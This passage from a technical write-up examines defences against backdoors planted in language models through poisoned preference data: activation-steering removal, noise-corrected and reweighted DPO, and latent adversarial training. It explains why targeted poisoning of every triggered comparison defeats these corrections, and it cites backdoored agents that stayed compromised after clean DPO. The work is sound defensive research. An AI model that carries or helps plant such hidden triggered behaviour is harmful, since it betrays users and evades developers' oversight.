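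The idea behind BEEAR has more support than its reliability. Iwahana and colleagues measured how triggers changed the activations in models with two backdoors for the same harmful goal. In the middle and later layers, the similarity between these changes was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same kind and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different kinds, where 1 means the same direction. But removing a planted backdoor that inserted insults did not reliably remove one that produced harmful answers.

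*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) reports that a single internal direction can represent a backdoor, but that this direction overlaps with those that control refusals. Deleting the backdoor direction made the models less safe, which suggests that finding the right direction is not enough to repair a model.

### Making preference training robust

Developers can also change the preference training itself. DPO uses pairs of answers to the same prompt $x$, one preferred ($y_w$) and one rejected ($y_l$). It compares the model's probabilities $\pi_\theta$ with those of a fixed earlier copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

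$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right], \qquad \ell(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m})$$

The margin $m$ measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one, and $\beta$ sets the scale. A larger margin gives a smaller loss. Swapping the two answers changes the sign of $m$.

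**Correcting for noise.** Suppose each preference has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of being swapped, below one half. A noise-corrected version of DPO replaces the loss with

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over the random swaps, the corrected loss equals the loss on the true preferences. For example, suppose ten people all prefer answer A to answer B, but an error swaps the answers in one record. Ordinary DPO would learn a 90% preference for A. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the corrected losses add up to $10\,\ell(m)$, the same total as without the error.

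An attacker who plants a backdoor targets prompts that contain the trigger rather than swapping preferences at random. If the trigger is a rare phrase, the attacker can supply every comparison that contains it and make them all favour the harmful answer. Even if only 10% of the data set is poisoned, all the comparisons with the trigger are, so the correction has no honest preferences to restore among them.

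The corrected version could even make the poisoning worse, because it keeps learning from pairs the model already fits, whereas ordinary DPO nearly stops. When the margin $m$ is large enough that the model's implied preference for the harmful answer is 99%, each poisoned pair pushes $m$ up with a strength of 0.01 in ordinary DPO and 0.135 in the corrected version.

Researchers use the name "distributionally robust DPO" for two opposite methods. One gives more weight to pairs that the model fits badly, to prepare for users whose preferences differ from those in the data. The other gives those pairs less weight because they may be unreliable. The first can weight pair $i$ in proportion to $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$ and the second in proportion to $e^{-\ell_i/\tau}$, where $\ell_i$ is the pair's loss and $\tau$ controls how uneven the weights are.

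With nine correct pairs at a loss of 0.1 each, one swapped pair at a loss of 4.6, and $\tau = 1$, the swapped pair has 10% of the weight in ordinary DPO, 91% in the first version and 0.1% in the second. The first version therefore has the same weakness to outliers as other reweighting methods, while the second follows the min–min approach of robust statistics. But the second version would probably not stop a consistent backdoor, because once the model has learned the backdoor, the poisoned pairs have a low loss and keep their weight.

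Both the noise correction and the version that gives less weight to badly fitted pairs are well suited to randomly swapped preference labels, so good results on random swaps are a poor guide to how they would perform under a deliberate attack. There is little evidence on how well either method handles preference data crafted by an attacker.

Ordinary DPO has performed poorly at removing backdoors in experiments. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, further DPO on clean preferences left four of the five backdoored models with safety scores of −4.3 or lower when the trigger was present. In Hu and colleagues' largest agent, the backdoor's success rate was 92.0% before DPO and 91.3% after it.

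DPO with latent adversarial training is also a robust form of DPO. Its inner search minimises the DPO loss with the two answers swapped. Since $\ell(-m)$ is smallest where $\ell(m)$ is largest, this is the same as finding the worst case for the ordinary DPO loss within the radius. The team tested it on models backdoored through crafted feedback, but they applied it after the poisoning and used clean feedback. A developer who trains on the poisoned feedback itself would not have that clean signal.

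### No tests on poisoned pretraining

No published study seems to have used worst-case training throughout a large pretraining run on poisoned text. Even the seven inner steps common for images would require about eight times as much compute. The tests of latent adversarial training and BEEAR described here used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which attackers had poisoned during fine-tuning or through human feedback.

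Researchers do not yet know whether either method can remove a backdoor learned in pretraining. They could test this fairly easily, because Hu and colleagues have published their code and a repair takes far less computation than pretraining. The defender in such a test should not know that the hidden behaviour is a download command, since a real developer would have no reason to look for it.
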